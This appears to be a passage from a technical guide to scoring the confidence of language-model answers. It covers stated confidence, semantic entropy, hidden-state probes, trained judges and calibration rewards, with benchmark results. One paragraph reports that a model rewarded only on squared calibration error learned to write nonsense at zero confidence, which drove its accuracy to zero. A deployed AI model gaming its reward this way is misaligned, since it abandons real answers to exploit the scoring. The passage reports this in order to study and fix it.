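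All 200 questions were multiple choice, so the scores don't carry over to free-form answers. Four options give the model a natural probability for a guess, 25%, and let it eliminate candidates. On the unknowable questions, strong models stated about 25% but guessed right far more often, which would rarely happen if they had to supply the answer themselves. Asking for a probability works just as well without options, and the large differences between models, even from one company, are a good reason to test each model separately.

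*Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (Lee, 2026) shows how much it can help to give a model options. Six models had to match three handwritten exam answers to a list of the writers' ages and genders. Claude Fable 5 identified the 17-year-old's answer in 33 of 36 attempts. When it had to estimate the age without a list, it came within three years only 26% of the time.

Lee also found that stated confidence differed more between models than between one model's right and wrong answers. In the matching task, DeepSeek V4 was right 23% of the time with an average stated confidence of 88%, while Claude Fable 5 was right 94% of the time with an average of 67%. In five of the six models, confidence was either uncorrelated or negatively correlated with correctness. Lee chose the three texts because they defy stereotypes about age, so the results are weak evidence of how often stated confidence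 fails on ordinary questions, but they do show that a threshold tuned on one model can be badly wrong for another.

#### Wrong answers stated at 80 or above

*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, September 2026) audited six leading models on a task closer to office work. Each model used search tools to answer 41 questions about a folder of invented finance documents, three times each. When the folder also held irrelevant documents, the models gave 167 wrong answers with a numerical confidence. That confidence was 80 or above for 120 of them (72%) and below 50 for only 15.

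These figures depend on the grading. The automatic grader accepted an answer only if it contained the reference answer, so it rejected some correct answers written differently, such as "$8.4M" for "$8.4 million". Under a provisional regrading, the share of wrong answers with a stated confidence of 80 or above fell to about 50%. Sánchez warns against quoting either figure without naming the grading method and the set of answers. Also, one author at one company did the audit, and some of the errors may have come from failed searches rather than gaps in the models' knowledge.

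An operator setting a threshold needs the reverse, the share of high-confidence answers that are wrong, and Sánchez's data allow a rough calculation for two models. In the harder version, GPT-5.6 Sol gave a confidence of 90 or above for 118 of its 123 answers, and 22 of those 118 were wrong by the original grading. Withholding the other five would cut selective risk only from 21% to 19%. Claude Fable 5 gave 90 or above for 81 of its 118 scored answers, and keeping only those would lower selective risk from 19% to 11%. Fable 5 had run out of its search allowance on more than half of the questions, so its lower confidence scores may partly reflect searches that it could not finish.

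### Why post-training distorts the scores

A model trained only to predict text often has well-calibrated token probabilities. Developers then post-train it into an assistant, commonly with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards replies that people prefer. This trains the model to put nearly all its probability on the preferred reply, instead of giving each reply a probability that matches how often it would be correct. Tian and colleagues found that RLHF generally worsened the calibration of Llama-70B's token probabilities.

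Kadavath and colleagues saw the same problem in their own RLHF models and largely fixed it on three tests by dividing the models' raw scores by a single temperature of 2.5 before converting them to probabilities. This makes extreme probabilities less extreme. For a two-option score such as P(True), it means dividing the log-odds by 2.5, so 0.99 becomes 0.86 and 0.90 becomes 0.71. The researchers warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might cause distortions that this adjustment can't undo, and today's models have had far more reinforcement learning than those of 2022.

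Tian and colleagues recommended asking the model for its confidence because they found that stated confidence keeps some of the calibration that token probabilities lose in post-training. Post-training may still affect stated confidence. Lee cites a 2026 paper by Xie and colleagues, which attributes overconfidence to training methods that optimise a reward and reports better calibration after training on example answers alone.

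### Clustering on round numbers

Xiong and colleagues found that most of the confidence values stated by the models they tested were multiples of five between 80% and 100%. They suggest that models copy the way people talk about confidence. Newer models' scores can also cluster. On *Confidence Bench*, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gave nearly all its answers a confidence of either about 25% or 80% to 100%. In Sánchez's audit, GPT-5.6 Sol gave all 123 of its answers confidence scores between 90 and 100 when the folder contained no irrelevant documents.

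Suppose a model states 95% confidence in 700 of 1,000 answers, 90% in 200 and 80% in 100. The operator can only choose a coverage of 100%, 90%, 70% or 0%. If 15% of the answers at 95% are wrong, no threshold can bring selective risk down to 10% unless the system stops answering altogether. Recalibration would correct the 95% to 85%, but the 700 answers would still share one score, so a threshold couldn't separate them.

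If token probabilities are available, a developer can spread the scores out by averaging the percentages the model might have written, weighted by their probabilities. For example, if the model gives "95" a probability of 0.6, "80" a probability of 0.3 and "50" a probability of 0.1, the average is 86. Another answer whose most likely percentage is also 95 may have a different average, which breaks the tie. Lin, Hilton and Evans used an expected value of this kind in some of their tests. Asking for a percentage with two decimal places is easier, but the extra digits may not carry any information.

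### Whether longer reasoning helps

Early results suggested that reasoning improved answers without making confidence scores more informative. When Xiong and colleagues told GPT-4 to reason step by step on school maths problems, it got 93.6% right and stated 100% confidence every time. Its calibration error was only 0.064, but identical scores cannot be used to tell wrong answers from right ones. Tian and colleagues also found that step-by-step reasoning did not improve calibration.

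Current reasoning models learn to work through problems at length, so results from prompts in 2023 may not apply to them. *Confidence Bench* ran GPT-5 at three levels of reasoning effort. Its Brier score improved from 0.141 at the low setting to 0.117 at the standard setting, but did not improve further at the high setting, where it was 0.121. A model can improve its Brier score by answering more questions correctly, without judging its own answers any better, so these numbers don't show whether reasoning improves the confidence scores themselves.

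Questions without an answer may give the opposite result. ffrench-Constant and colleagues cite *AbstentionBench* (2025), a test of whether models decline unanswerable questions, as finding that training models to reason can make them worse at declining. Both results could hold, because working through a calculation can expose a mistake, while a long argument about an unanswerable question may only make a guess look justified.

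Reasoning can also make token scores less informative. A model's reasoning has often named the final answer before the model writes it, so the answer's tokens may have probabilities near 1 whether or not the answer is right. However, Kumaran and colleagues found informative probabilities in the one reasoning model that they tested on simple visual tasks. A developer should therefore compare scores with and without reasoning on graded questions before relying on either.

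### Choosing a score by access

What a developer can use depends mainly on what the model's provider reveals.

| Score | Access needed | Extra cost per answer | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | Probabilities of the answer's tokens | None | Too low for long answers and for those with many wordings |
| Length-normalised probability | Probabilities of the answer's tokens | None | Too high for long, fluent wrong answers |
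| P(True) | Probabilities of "True" and "False" as the next token | One call with a one-token reply; longer input if the prompt includes examples | Too high for the model's own plausible mistakes |
| Stated confidence | Text only | A few tokens, or a second call | Bunches at high, round numbers |

If token probabilities are available, P(True) with graded examples is the best starting point for answers that vary in wording. The length-normalised score needs no extra model calls and may be enough for names, dates and numbers in a fixed short format. A few hundred graded answers are enough to compare the two roughly by AUROC. Access to probabilities doesn't guarantee a good score, though. In one comparison by Xiong and colleagues, the AUROC was 0.605 for a method with access to the model's probabilities and 0.522 for one without, and neither method would be much use for setting a threshold.

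If the provider returns only text, stated confidence is the cheapest option, preferably with the model asked for several candidate answers in the same reply. A developer can also estimate P(True) by asking the true-or-false question repeatedly and taking the share of "true" replies, as Tian and colleagues did. Ten calls allow only eleven possible scores, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. On trivia questions, with gpt-3.5-turbo and no examples in the prompt, estimating P(True) this way did worse than stated confidence, with a calibration error of 0.164 against 0.068.

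None of these scores is reliable when the model has learned a falsehood. GPT-4's stated confidence had a calibration error of 0.024 on ordinary trivia but 0.350 on TruthfulQA. P(True) has the same weakness, because a model that repeats a common myth is likely to call it true when asked. If the questions cover topics with well-known misconceptions, the developer should include questions about those misconceptions in the calibration set and check their scores separately.

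## Scores from agreement among repeated answers

A developer can also ask the model the same question several times and compare the answers. Models usually pick each token partly at random, so a guess tends to change between attempts, while a well-learned fact tends to keep the same meaning even if the wording differs. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) give the example of a model asked for the target of the drug sotorasib. Given identical instructions, it sometimes answered KRAS G12C, which is correct, and sometimes KRAS G12D. They call wrong answers that vary arbitrarily like this "confabulations".

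The simplest agreement score is the share of answers that match the most common one. Tian and colleagues used this score as their baseline. It works with any model that returns text, but it requires deciding when two free-form answers match.

### Semantic entropy, step by step

Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, introduced semantic entropy, which measures how widely the sampled answers are spread over different meanings. The calculation has four steps:

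1. Sample several answers to the question, often five or ten.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each entails the other, meaning that if either is true, so is the other. The check includes the question, because "Paris" alone asserts nothing, but as a reply to "What is the capital of France?" it means the same as "The capital of France is Paris".
3. Find the probability *p*(*c*) of each group *c*. If token probabilities are available, add up those of the answers in the group and divide by the total for all groups. Otherwise, use the group's share of the samples.
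4. Compute the entropy, SE = −Σ *p*(*c*) ln *p*(*c*), summed over the groups.

Suppose a model answers the question about Zeus's city ten times, and the answers fall into three groups.

| Meaning | Answers | Share *p* | −*p* ln *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olympia | 7 | 0.7 | 0.25 |
| Corinth | 2 | 0.2 | 0.32 |
| Athens | 1 | 0.1 | 0.23 |
| Total | 10 | 1.0 | 0.80 |

The semantic entropy is 0.80 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. It would be 0 if all ten answers agreed and ln 10, or 2.30, if all ten differed in meaning. Without the grouping step, ten different wordings would give 2.30 even if they all named Olympia. In an example from Kuhn and colleagues, a model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5, "It's Paris" 0.4 and "London" 0.1. The entropy is 0.94 over the three strings but 0.33 over the two meanings.

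### Turning entropy into a probability

High entropy indicates doubt, and the scale runs past 1, so an entropy of 0.80 doesn't mean the answer has an 80% or 20% chance of being correct. *HalluScan* (2026) divides the entropy by the logarithm of the number of samples, which in the Zeus example gives 0.80/2.30, or 0.35. Subtracting that from 1 gives 0.65, which lies between 0 and 1 but still isn't an estimate of accuracy.

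To convert entropy into a confidence score, the developer needs graded answers. If 124 of 200 calibration answers with an entropy near 0.80 are correct, the system can give new answers with similar entropy a confidence score of 0.62. Without this conversion, the raw values can be poorly calibrated. In *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026), semantic entropy for the small model Llama-3.2-1B had a respectable AUROC of 0.77 on one benchmark but a calibration error of 0.45.

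Entropy measures uncertainty across all the samples, so "Olympia" and "Athens" would both get 0.80 in the example, although seven samples support "Olympia" and only one supports "Athens". Entropy can also be lower for a question whose best answer has less support. If the ten answers to another question split evenly between two meanings, the entropy is 0.69, even though each meaning has only half the samples, compared with 70% for "Olympia". The share of samples that agree with the displayed answer avoids both problems, and a developer can compute it from the same groups. This share also needs calibrating, because answers with 70% agreement may not be correct 70% of the time.

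### Evidence that agreement predicts correctness

Kuhn and colleagues tested semantic entropy on about 8,000 questions each from TriviaQA, a trivia dataset, and CoQA, where a supplied passage contains the answer. They sampled ten answers per question from OPT, a family of models with up to 30 billion parameters. With the largest model, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.83 on TriviaQA and 0.77 on CoQA. It did better than the entropy of the strings, the average word overlap between answers, and P(True). Counting the distinct meanings gave 0.79 and 0.66. On TriviaQA, the model gave an average of 3.9 distinct meanings when its answer was wrong and 1.9 when it was right.

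These AUROCs rely on ROUGE-L labels, which can distort comparisons between scores, but Kuhn and colleagues got similar results with exact matching.

Farquhar and colleagues ran a broader test with six models of 7 to 70 billion parameters and five sets of questions, covering trivia, general knowledge, life sciences, real search queries and school maths. They withheld the supporting passages to make the questions harder. Averaged over the 30 combinations, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.698 for P(True), 0.691 for the entropy of the strings and 0.687 for a classifier trained on the model's internal state. The version of semantic entropy that only counts answers did about as well as the one that uses token probabilities, so the method also works for models that return only text. Farquhar and colleagues expected P(True), which improved with model size, to become more competitive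 in very capable models.

*SelfCheckGPT* (2023) instead uses repeated answers to score one particular response, which gets a poor score if the other samples don't support it. The test set was 238 passages by GPT-3, mostly about people, in which annotators had labelled each sentence for accuracy. SelfCheckGPT beat the other methods in the test, including some that used token probabilities. The best version prompted a language model to compare the texts, which took a lot of computation.

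### How agreement compares with newer scores

Semantic entropy no longer leads on newer models. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* compared 24 methods that need only a model's text output. It tested free-form questions on two Qwen3 models, DeepSeek-V3.2, and GPT-5-mini, with five sampled answers per question. The table gives average AUROCs over three question sets.

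| Score | Answers generated | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence in one answer | 1 | 0.72 |
| Stated probabilities for several candidates | 1 | 0.77 |
| Semantic entropy | 6 | 0.76 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 6 | 0.78 |
| Stated probabilities for several candidates, averaged over samples | 5 | 0.83 |

The prompt for several candidate answers called for probabilities that sum to one and included "None of the above" as an option. With a single reply, it matched semantic entropy, which used six replies. On trivia questions with GPT-5-mini, the difference was large, at 0.83 against 0.71. Each figure for one model and question set comes from about 500 questions, so gaps of one or two points mean little. But a developer should try the single-reply prompt before paying for repeated replies.

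Repeated answers are more useful when combined with stated confidence. Averaging the stated probabilities within each group of equivalent answers raised the mean AUROC from 0.77 to 0.83. The strongest methods overall also combined signals. One of them, DiNCo, gives equal weight to agreement among samples and to the stated confidence, which it scales down if the model also gives high confidence to competing answers.

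Semantic entropy is still much better than a plain token score at identifying wrong answers. Zhang and colleagues used semantic entropy and log-probability, a token score, to choose which answers to withhold at the same coverage. Averaged over nine pairings of model and question set, 85% of the answers withheld using semantic entropy were wrong, compared with 59% using log-probability.

Some variants replace all-or-nothing grouping with degrees of similarity, so partly overlapping answers count as partly agreeing. Two of these, kernel language entropy and a nearest-neighbour version, each averaged 0.78 in the same comparison of 24 methods, 0.02 above the original.

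*Semantic Token Clustering for Efficient Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models* (2026) avoids the need for repeated answers by grouping tokens with related meanings and adding up their probabilities. On real search queries, this gave AUROCs of 0.77 to 0.83 across six models, 0.03 to 0.06 higher than the same probabilities without grouping.

### Choosing how to sample and compare

#### Number of samples

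Ten samples plus a separate answer to display require eleven generations instead of one. The generations can run in parallel, so computation increases more than waiting time, but a reasoning model has to repeat its reasoning for each sample. *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?* (2026) puts the overhead of semantic entropy at five to ten times the normal computation, most of which a probe that predicts the entropy from the model's internal state can avoid.

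Comparing the answers takes less computation than generating them. Ten answers make 45 pairs, but each new answer needs to be compared with only one member of each existing group. Sorting ten answers into groups of 7, 2 and 1 takes between 11 and 23 comparisons, depending on the order, and each comparison runs in both directions. Kuhn and colleagues used a comparison model with 1.5 billion parameters, far smaller than the model that wrote the answers.

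Using fewer samples saves money but misses rare alternatives. If a model gives a competing answer 10% of the time, five samples will miss it in 59% of cases and ten samples in 35%. The measured entropy therefore tends to be too low. *SENECA* (2026) proposes an estimate for small samples that allows for meanings not yet seen. Small samples also produce few distinct scores. For example, two samples can only match or differ. Kuhn and colleagues found that fewer than twenty samples were often enough, and Farquhar and colleagues settled on ten.

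#### Temperature

The sampling temperature controls how random the answers are. If it is too low, the samples are nearly identical and don't reflect the model's uncertainty, while a temperature that is too high causes errors the model would not normally make. Kuhn and colleagues got their best results at 0.5. Farquhar and colleagues used 1 and found that the details of sampling made little difference. Since the best value may depend on the model, a developer can compare two or three settings on graded questions. The chosen setting should then stay fixed, because changing it changes the scores and makes the earlier calibration invalid.

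#### The model that judges equivalence

Kuhn and colleagues checked 300 answers by hand and found that their comparison model's judgments were right 92.7% of the time on TriviaQA and 95.5% on CoQA. Farquhar and colleagues chose GPT-3.5 to compare answers because its judgments agreed well with people's.

The judge can be too strict. A model asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service answered "1 October 1998" in some samples and "1998" in others. The judge put these in separate groups, so a correct answer got a high entropy. A judge that is too lenient does more harm, because it hides real disagreement. Measures of general similarity tend to be too lenient, since two sentences can differ only in the name or date that answers the question. The developer should read some of the groups and write rules for dates, rounding and partial names that match the grader's rules.

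#### The answer that the user sees

In their experiments, Farquhar and colleagues graded an extra answer, generated at a temperature of 0.1 to approximate the model's best attempt. This answer usually belongs to the largest group, but not always. If it named Athens in the example above, nine of the ten samples would contradict it.

The system can check which group the extra answer belongs to, or it can skip generating the extra answer and show one from the largest group. In the comparison of 24 methods, choosing the answer from the group with the highest average stated confidence raised accuracy by about one percentage point. The calibration set must contain answers chosen by whichever rule the developer picks.

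### When every answer repeats the same mistake

A model that has learned a myth may repeat it in all ten samples. The entropy is then 0, the same as if it had repeated a correct answer. Farquhar and colleagues state that their method does not help with such systematic errors.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured the problem on trivia and science questions. They counted a model's wrong main answer as a consistent error if fifteen samples all had the same meaning as that answer. Across nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but the number of consistent ones stayed level or rose slightly, so consistent errors made up a larger share of the larger models' mistakes. All nine models date from 2024, so the trend may not extend to current systems.

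On four models, semantic entropy separated inconsistent errors from correct answers with AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.92. For consistent errors, the AUROCs were 0.36 to 0.54, at chance or worse. The AUROC can fall below 0.5 because consistent errors have almost no entropy by definition, while the samples for some correct answers vary. P(True) did better on consistent errors, at 0.53 to 0.75, which is a reason to combine it with agreement.

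Li, Dai and Li (2026), in *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection*, report that all ten samples were identical for about 12% of the wrong answers LLaMA3-8B-Instruct gave on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages. The figure would be higher if it included wrong answers whose samples had the same meaning in different words.

Consistent errors also limit how far a threshold can reduce selective risk. When all the samples agree on a wrong answer, it gets the same top score as a correct answer on which they all agree, so no threshold can separate the two. The same problem arises when a model states 95% confidence in most of its answers.

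Li and colleagues tried to make the errors less uniform by training models on several wordings of each correct answer. The best version raised semantic entropy's AUROC for Qwen2.5-7B on trivia from 0.732 to 0.839. Ordinary fine-tuning alone raised it to 0.803, so the varied wordings account for only about a third of the gain. The method requires access to the model's weights.

### Checking answers that agree

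#### Rephrasing the question

Rewording the question can expose an error that depends on the original phrasing. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) separates errors that at least one rewording corrects from those that persist through every rewording. It uses "confabulation" for the persistent errors, which is almost the opposite of Farquhar and colleagues' usage.

Rewording the prompt seems least likely to expose errors that reflect common misconceptions or that models make with high certainty. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026) found that most errors on TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, persisted across prompts, while many more of those on a medical benchmark appeared under some prompts but not others. On TruthfulQA, SelfCheckGPT's scores clearly tracked whether an answer stayed the same across prompts (*p* < 0.001), but the evidence that they tracked correctness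 was weak (*p* = 0.065). *HACK* (2025) found that errors models make with high certainty despite having the correct knowledge were more consistent across prompts than other errors.

In the comparison of 24 methods, two scores based on answers to the original question and four rewordings of it had mean AUROCs of 0.78 and 0.76, about the same as scores from asking the original question five times. Those averages cover all errors, so they don't show how many consistently repeated wrong answers rewording the question helped detect.

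#### Asking another model

A second model may not have learned the same falsehoods as the first. Tan and colleagues found that Llama3.1-70B consistently repeated only 9.6% of Qwen2.5-14B's consistent errors. *Verify when Uncertain* (2025) compares one model's sampled answers with another's, and estimates that even a weaker second model can improve error detection for Llama-3-70B-Instruct on trivia. Tan and colleagues estimate that such methods require 10 to 20 extra generations per question.

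Other studies find much more overlap. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) looked at multiple-choice questions that both models in a pair got wrong. Two models choosing at random among three wrong options would agree a third of the time, but two related Llama models agreed 97% of the time. Agreement was higher between models from the same company and between more accurate models. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of fifteen models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

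These figures are compatible with the 9.6% because the studies counted different things. Tan and colleagues counted all of Qwen's consistent errors, including those on questions that Llama answered correctly, whereas the two multiple-choice studies counted only questions that the models being compared got wrong. Wrong answers are also more likely to coincide when models choose from a short list of options than when they answer in free-form text. Even when a vote among models picks worse answers than the best model, their disagreement can still be a useful warning. The safest choice is a capable second model from a different company, tested on the questions where the first model's samples all agree.

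#### Looking up evidence

Retrieved documents can contradict a falsehood that every available model has learned. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* recommends semantic entropy as a safety gate in medical settings. It also recommends drawing answers from a pre-approved set of sources, so that the system can decline to answer when those sources contain no evidence.

A system that looks up evidence only when the entropy is high will never check an error that the model makes consistently. Where mistakes have serious consequences, the system should also check the answers on which all the samples agree, or at least a random portion of them. When the model answers from documents, ten samples based on the same outdated page will probably repeat the same outdated answer, so agreement among samples counts as evidence only if the samples use different sources.

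## Scores from trained judges and from the model's internal states

Developers with thousands of graded answers can train a scorer on them. The scorer can be a separate model that reads each question and answer, a small classifier that reads the answering model's internal state, or the answering model itself, trained to state its confidence more accurately. Training can fix faults that rescaling can't, such as scoring wrong answers above correct ones. But the scorer learns any pattern that correlates with correctness in the training questions, including ones that have nothing to do with truth.

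### A separate judge

A trained judge is a language model fine-tuned on questions, answers and correctness labels. It estimates the probability that an answer to a new question is correct. Live questions have no reference answer, so the estimate depends on what the judge learned from its original training and from the labelled examples.

Lin, Hilton and Evans built an early judge for TruthfulQA in 2021. They fine-tuned a GPT-3 model with 6.7 billion parameters on answers labelled true or false, and it agreed with human labels on 90% to 96% of answers from model families left out of its training. However, those answers were all to TruthfulQA questions, so this agreement is weak evidence of the judge's accuracy on other subjects. Newer models also write longer and more qualified answers than those in its training data. OpenAI shut down the original GPT-3 models in January 2024, so later users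 had to train replacements.

In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained a judge based on Qwen2.5-7B on maths solutions by another version of the same model. Its AUROC was 0.78 on new maths questions but averaged 0.55, close to chance, on five question sets from other fields. Using such a judge also means running a second large model on every answer.

### Probes of hidden states

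A probe needs far less computation because it uses numbers that the answering model has already produced. At each token, every layer of the model computes a list of numbers called a hidden state, 4,096 of them in Llama 3 8B. The probe is a small classifier that turns one of these lists into a confidence score. A developer builds it in five steps:

1. Have the model answer the training questions, and grade the answers.
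2. For each answer, record the hidden state **h** at a chosen token and layer.
3. Fit a logistic regression, which finds weights **w** and a constant *b* so that P(correct) = 1/(1 + e^−(**w**·**h** + *b*)) matches the labels as closely as possible. A penalty on large weights reduces overfitting.
4. Choose the layer and the strength of the penalty on separate development questions.
5. For each new answer, record the hidden state at the same token and layer, and compute the probability. If **w**·**h** + *b* is 1.5, for example, the score is 0.82.

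A probe can score well on a test question because it was trained on the same question, so the training and test sets need to be split carefully. Zhang and colleagues removed training questions that also appeared in the test set, and kept any duplicates together in either the fitting set or the development set.

In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell trained a classifier on hidden states to tell true statements from false ones, with an average accuracy of 71% to 83% depending on the model. Most of their statements came from prepared lists of facts, not from a model's answers. In 2024, Kossen and colleagues trained probes to predict semantic entropy instead of correctness. Training these probes requires no correctness labels, and a trained probe needs only one answer per question. But like semantic entropy, the probes do poorly on mistakes the model repeats consistently.

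#### Choosing the token

Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, found that probes work best in the middle to later layers, at the tokens that give the answer. If a model is asked for the capital of Connecticut and writes a sentence that names Hartford and then describes the city, those are the tokens for "Hartford". The researchers used a language model to locate the answer tokens. The table gives AUROCs for Mistral-7B-Instruct on trivia, maths, and sentences where a gender stereotype can suggest the wrong meaning of a pronoun.

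| Score | Trivia | Pronouns | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest token score within the answer | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.71 |
| P(True) | 0.66 | 0.45 | 0.48 |
| Probe at the end of the question | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.72 |
| Probe at the last token of the reply | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Probe at the answer itself | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.92 |

The probe's advantage over token scores can be small. With Llama 3 8B on trivia, the probe at the answer scored 0.83, while the lowest token score reached 0.79.

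Zhang and colleagues compared probes with semantic entropy on three models and three sets of factual questions. At an average coverage of 56%, selective risk was 31.5% with probes and 31.3% with semantic entropy, which required ten extra answers per question. Farquhar and colleagues found a much larger advantage for semantic entropy, so the result depends on how the probe is built and on the models and questions.

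#### New kinds of questions

Orgad and colleagues found that probes transferred only between tasks that need similar skills, such as recalling facts. On other tasks they were no better than token scores, and sometimes worse. Damani and colleagues fitted a probe to the final layer of a model trained on maths. The probe's AUROC fell from 0.65 on maths questions to an average of 0.53 on the five other sets. On SimpleQA it was 0.44, so wrong answers tended to score slightly higher than correct ones.

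### Training a model to state its confidence

Developers often train reasoning models by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. A lucky guess earns as much as a well-supported answer, and overconfidence costs nothing. Damani and colleagues made the reward depend on stated confidence as well. They call the method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The model writes its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong, and a confidence *q* between 0 and 1. If *c* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one, the reward is

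*R* = *c* − (*q* − *c*)².

At a confidence of 0.9, a correct answer earns 0.99 and a wrong one −0.81. At a confidence of 0.2, a wrong answer loses only 0.04.

#### Why the reward favours accurate confidence

Suppose an answer has a probability *p* of being correct. The reward is 1 − (1 − *q*)², or 2*q* − *q*², if it is correct, and −*q*² if it is wrong. The expected reward is therefore

E[*R*] = *p*(2*q* − *q*²) − (1 − *p*)*q*² = 2*pq* − *q*² = *p*² − (*q* − *p*)².

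The term (*q* − *p*)² is never negative and is zero only when *q* = *p*, so the model maximizes its expected reward by stating the true probability, which yields *p*². Since *p*² increases with *p*, the model also earns the most by choosing the answer most likely to be correct. If that answer has a probability of 0.6, stating 0.6 earns 0.36 on average, while stating 0.9 earns 0.27. Another answer with a probability of 0.3 can earn at most 0.09 on average.

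Without the reward for correctness, the best expected reward for an answer would be −*p*(1 − *p*). This is highest, at zero, when the answer is certain to be right or certain to be wrong, so the model could earn the maximum reward by writing nonsense with a confidence of 0. When Damani and colleagues trained a model on the squared error alone, it did this, and its accuracy fell to zero.

Another advantage of the squared error is that it never exceeds 1, the reward for a correct answer. A logarithmic penalty has no limit, so an answer with less than about a 0.65 probability of being correct has a negative expected reward even at the best possible *q*. The model would do better to give a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0. In a small test on predicting random draws, a model trained with the logarithmic penalty gave an invalid answer almost every time. On HotpotQA, a set of questions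 that require combining facts from several paragraphs, the logarithmic version did not have this problem and reached 59.5% accuracy, compared with 62.1% for the squared error.

#### Results

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions. They removed one or both of the paragraphs needed to answer from two-thirds of the questions, so the model would often have to guess. The table compares RLCR with several scores for a model trained on correctness alone, first on HotpotQA and then averaged over six other question sets.

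| Reward and score | HotpotQA: accuracy | AUROC | Calibration error | Other sets: accuracy | AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only, stated confidence | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Correctness only, average token probability | 63.0% | 0.72 | 0.36 | 53.9% | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| Correctness only, trained judge | 63.0% | 0.66 | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.58 | 0.24 |
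| Correctness only, probe | 63.0% | 0.55 | 0.10 | 53.9% | 0.53 | 0.38 |
| RLCR, stated confidence | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.68 | 0.21 |

The model trained on correctness alone gave almost every answer a confidence near 100%. RLCR fixed this, and accuracy on HotpotQA was 0.9 points lower, well within the sampling error of about three points.

A developer who only needs a threshold on familiar questions gains less from RLCR than the calibration errors suggest. The average token probability ranked HotpotQA answers about as well as RLCR did, and rescaling that probability on a calibration set could correct its values. RLCR ranked answers clearly better only on the other question sets. When trained and tested on maths, RLCR cut the calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10 with almost no change in accuracy, but its AUROC of 0.67 was well below the trained judge's 0.78.

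RLCR's confidence was still poorly calibrated on some unfamiliar questions. On SimpleQA, the model got 12% right with a calibration error of 0.34, so its confidence was too high. On CommonsenseQA, it got 91% right with an error of 0.30, so its confidence must have been mostly too low. Adding or subtracting a fixed amount from every confidence score would improve calibration on one set and worsen it on the other.

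Most of the improvement on HotpotQA came from the reward rather than the written analysis. When Damani and colleagues dropped the analysis at test time, the calibration error rose from 0.03 to 0.09, and the average reply shrank from 249 tokens to 113. Prompting the model rewarded only for correctness to write the same analysis reduced its error just from 0.37 to 0.34.

The gain also depends on the model. With the newer Qwen3-8B, RLCR reduced the calibration error on HotpotQA from 0.36 to 0.23. All the trained models had seven or eight billion parameters, so the results may not carry over to much larger systems. Rewarding a model for abstaining is a separate method that trains it to decide whether to answer instead of producing a score.

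### What a trained score detects

A probe can get a high AUROC without detecting truth, although researchers often describe probes as truth detectors. For example, if the training questions about famous people are mostly easy and those about obscure people mostly hard, the probe can do this by detecting fame. Its scores may still be useful on similar questions, but they will be too high for false answers about famous people.

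#### Difficulty and familiarity

Some of a probe's success comes from the question alone. In Orgad and colleagues' trivia test with Mistral, a probe applied at the end of the question, before the model had written anything, had an AUROC of 0.76, compared with 0.85 at the answer. About three-quarters of the probe's advantage over chance (0.5) was therefore available from the question. On maths the share was about half.

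*Learning to Trust Your Feelings* (2024) trains probes to predict difficulty directly. It labels a question "known" if every sampled answer is correct and "unknown" if every one is wrong. Such a probe can help decide whether to answer a question, but it can't distinguish a right answer from a wrong one when the model gives both to the same question.

*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) argues that hidden states mainly reflect whether the model is recalling something about the subject. A model may complete "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago" because Obama and Chicago often occur together in its training text. For an obscure person, it may name a city with no such link. Both answers are wrong, but the model produces "Chicago" through a process that closely resembles recalling a fact.

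To separate the two kinds of error, Cheang and colleagues blocked the model's attention to the subject's name and measured how much its prediction changed. They classed an error as associated with the subject if the change was larger than the average for correct answers. In Llama 3 8B, 16% of errors met this criterion. They then trained scorers to distinguish correct answers from each kind of error.

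| Score (Llama 3 8B) | AUROC, associated errors | AUROC, other errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probe at the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Token probability | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Wikipedia page views of the subject | 0.48 | 0.87 |

On associated errors, the probe was better than chance but far too weak to support a strict threshold. These errors made up about 29% of all errors on the most popular subjects, so operators whose users ask mostly about well-known people and places should expect more of them. On the other errors, a count of page views, which uses nothing from inside the model, did nearly as well as the probe. Cheang and colleagues used the model's internal behaviour to sort the errors, which explains part of the difference between the two kinds. They also tested only short sentence completions, not longer replies.

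#### Controls

One control is a classifier that uses only simple features of the question. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) fits one to features such as year, subject, length and keywords. A probe provides evidence of information inside the model only if it beats this baseline by more than the normal variation between test splits.

The same paper describes how the choice of questions can inflate a probe's score. If a test combines easy questions about older events with questions about events after the model's training ended, the model will get nearly all the older ones right and nearly all the newer ones wrong. A probe can then do well by detecting that a question mentions 2025. Adding obscure older questions that the model gets wrong, and testing the probe on older questions alone, removes this shortcut.

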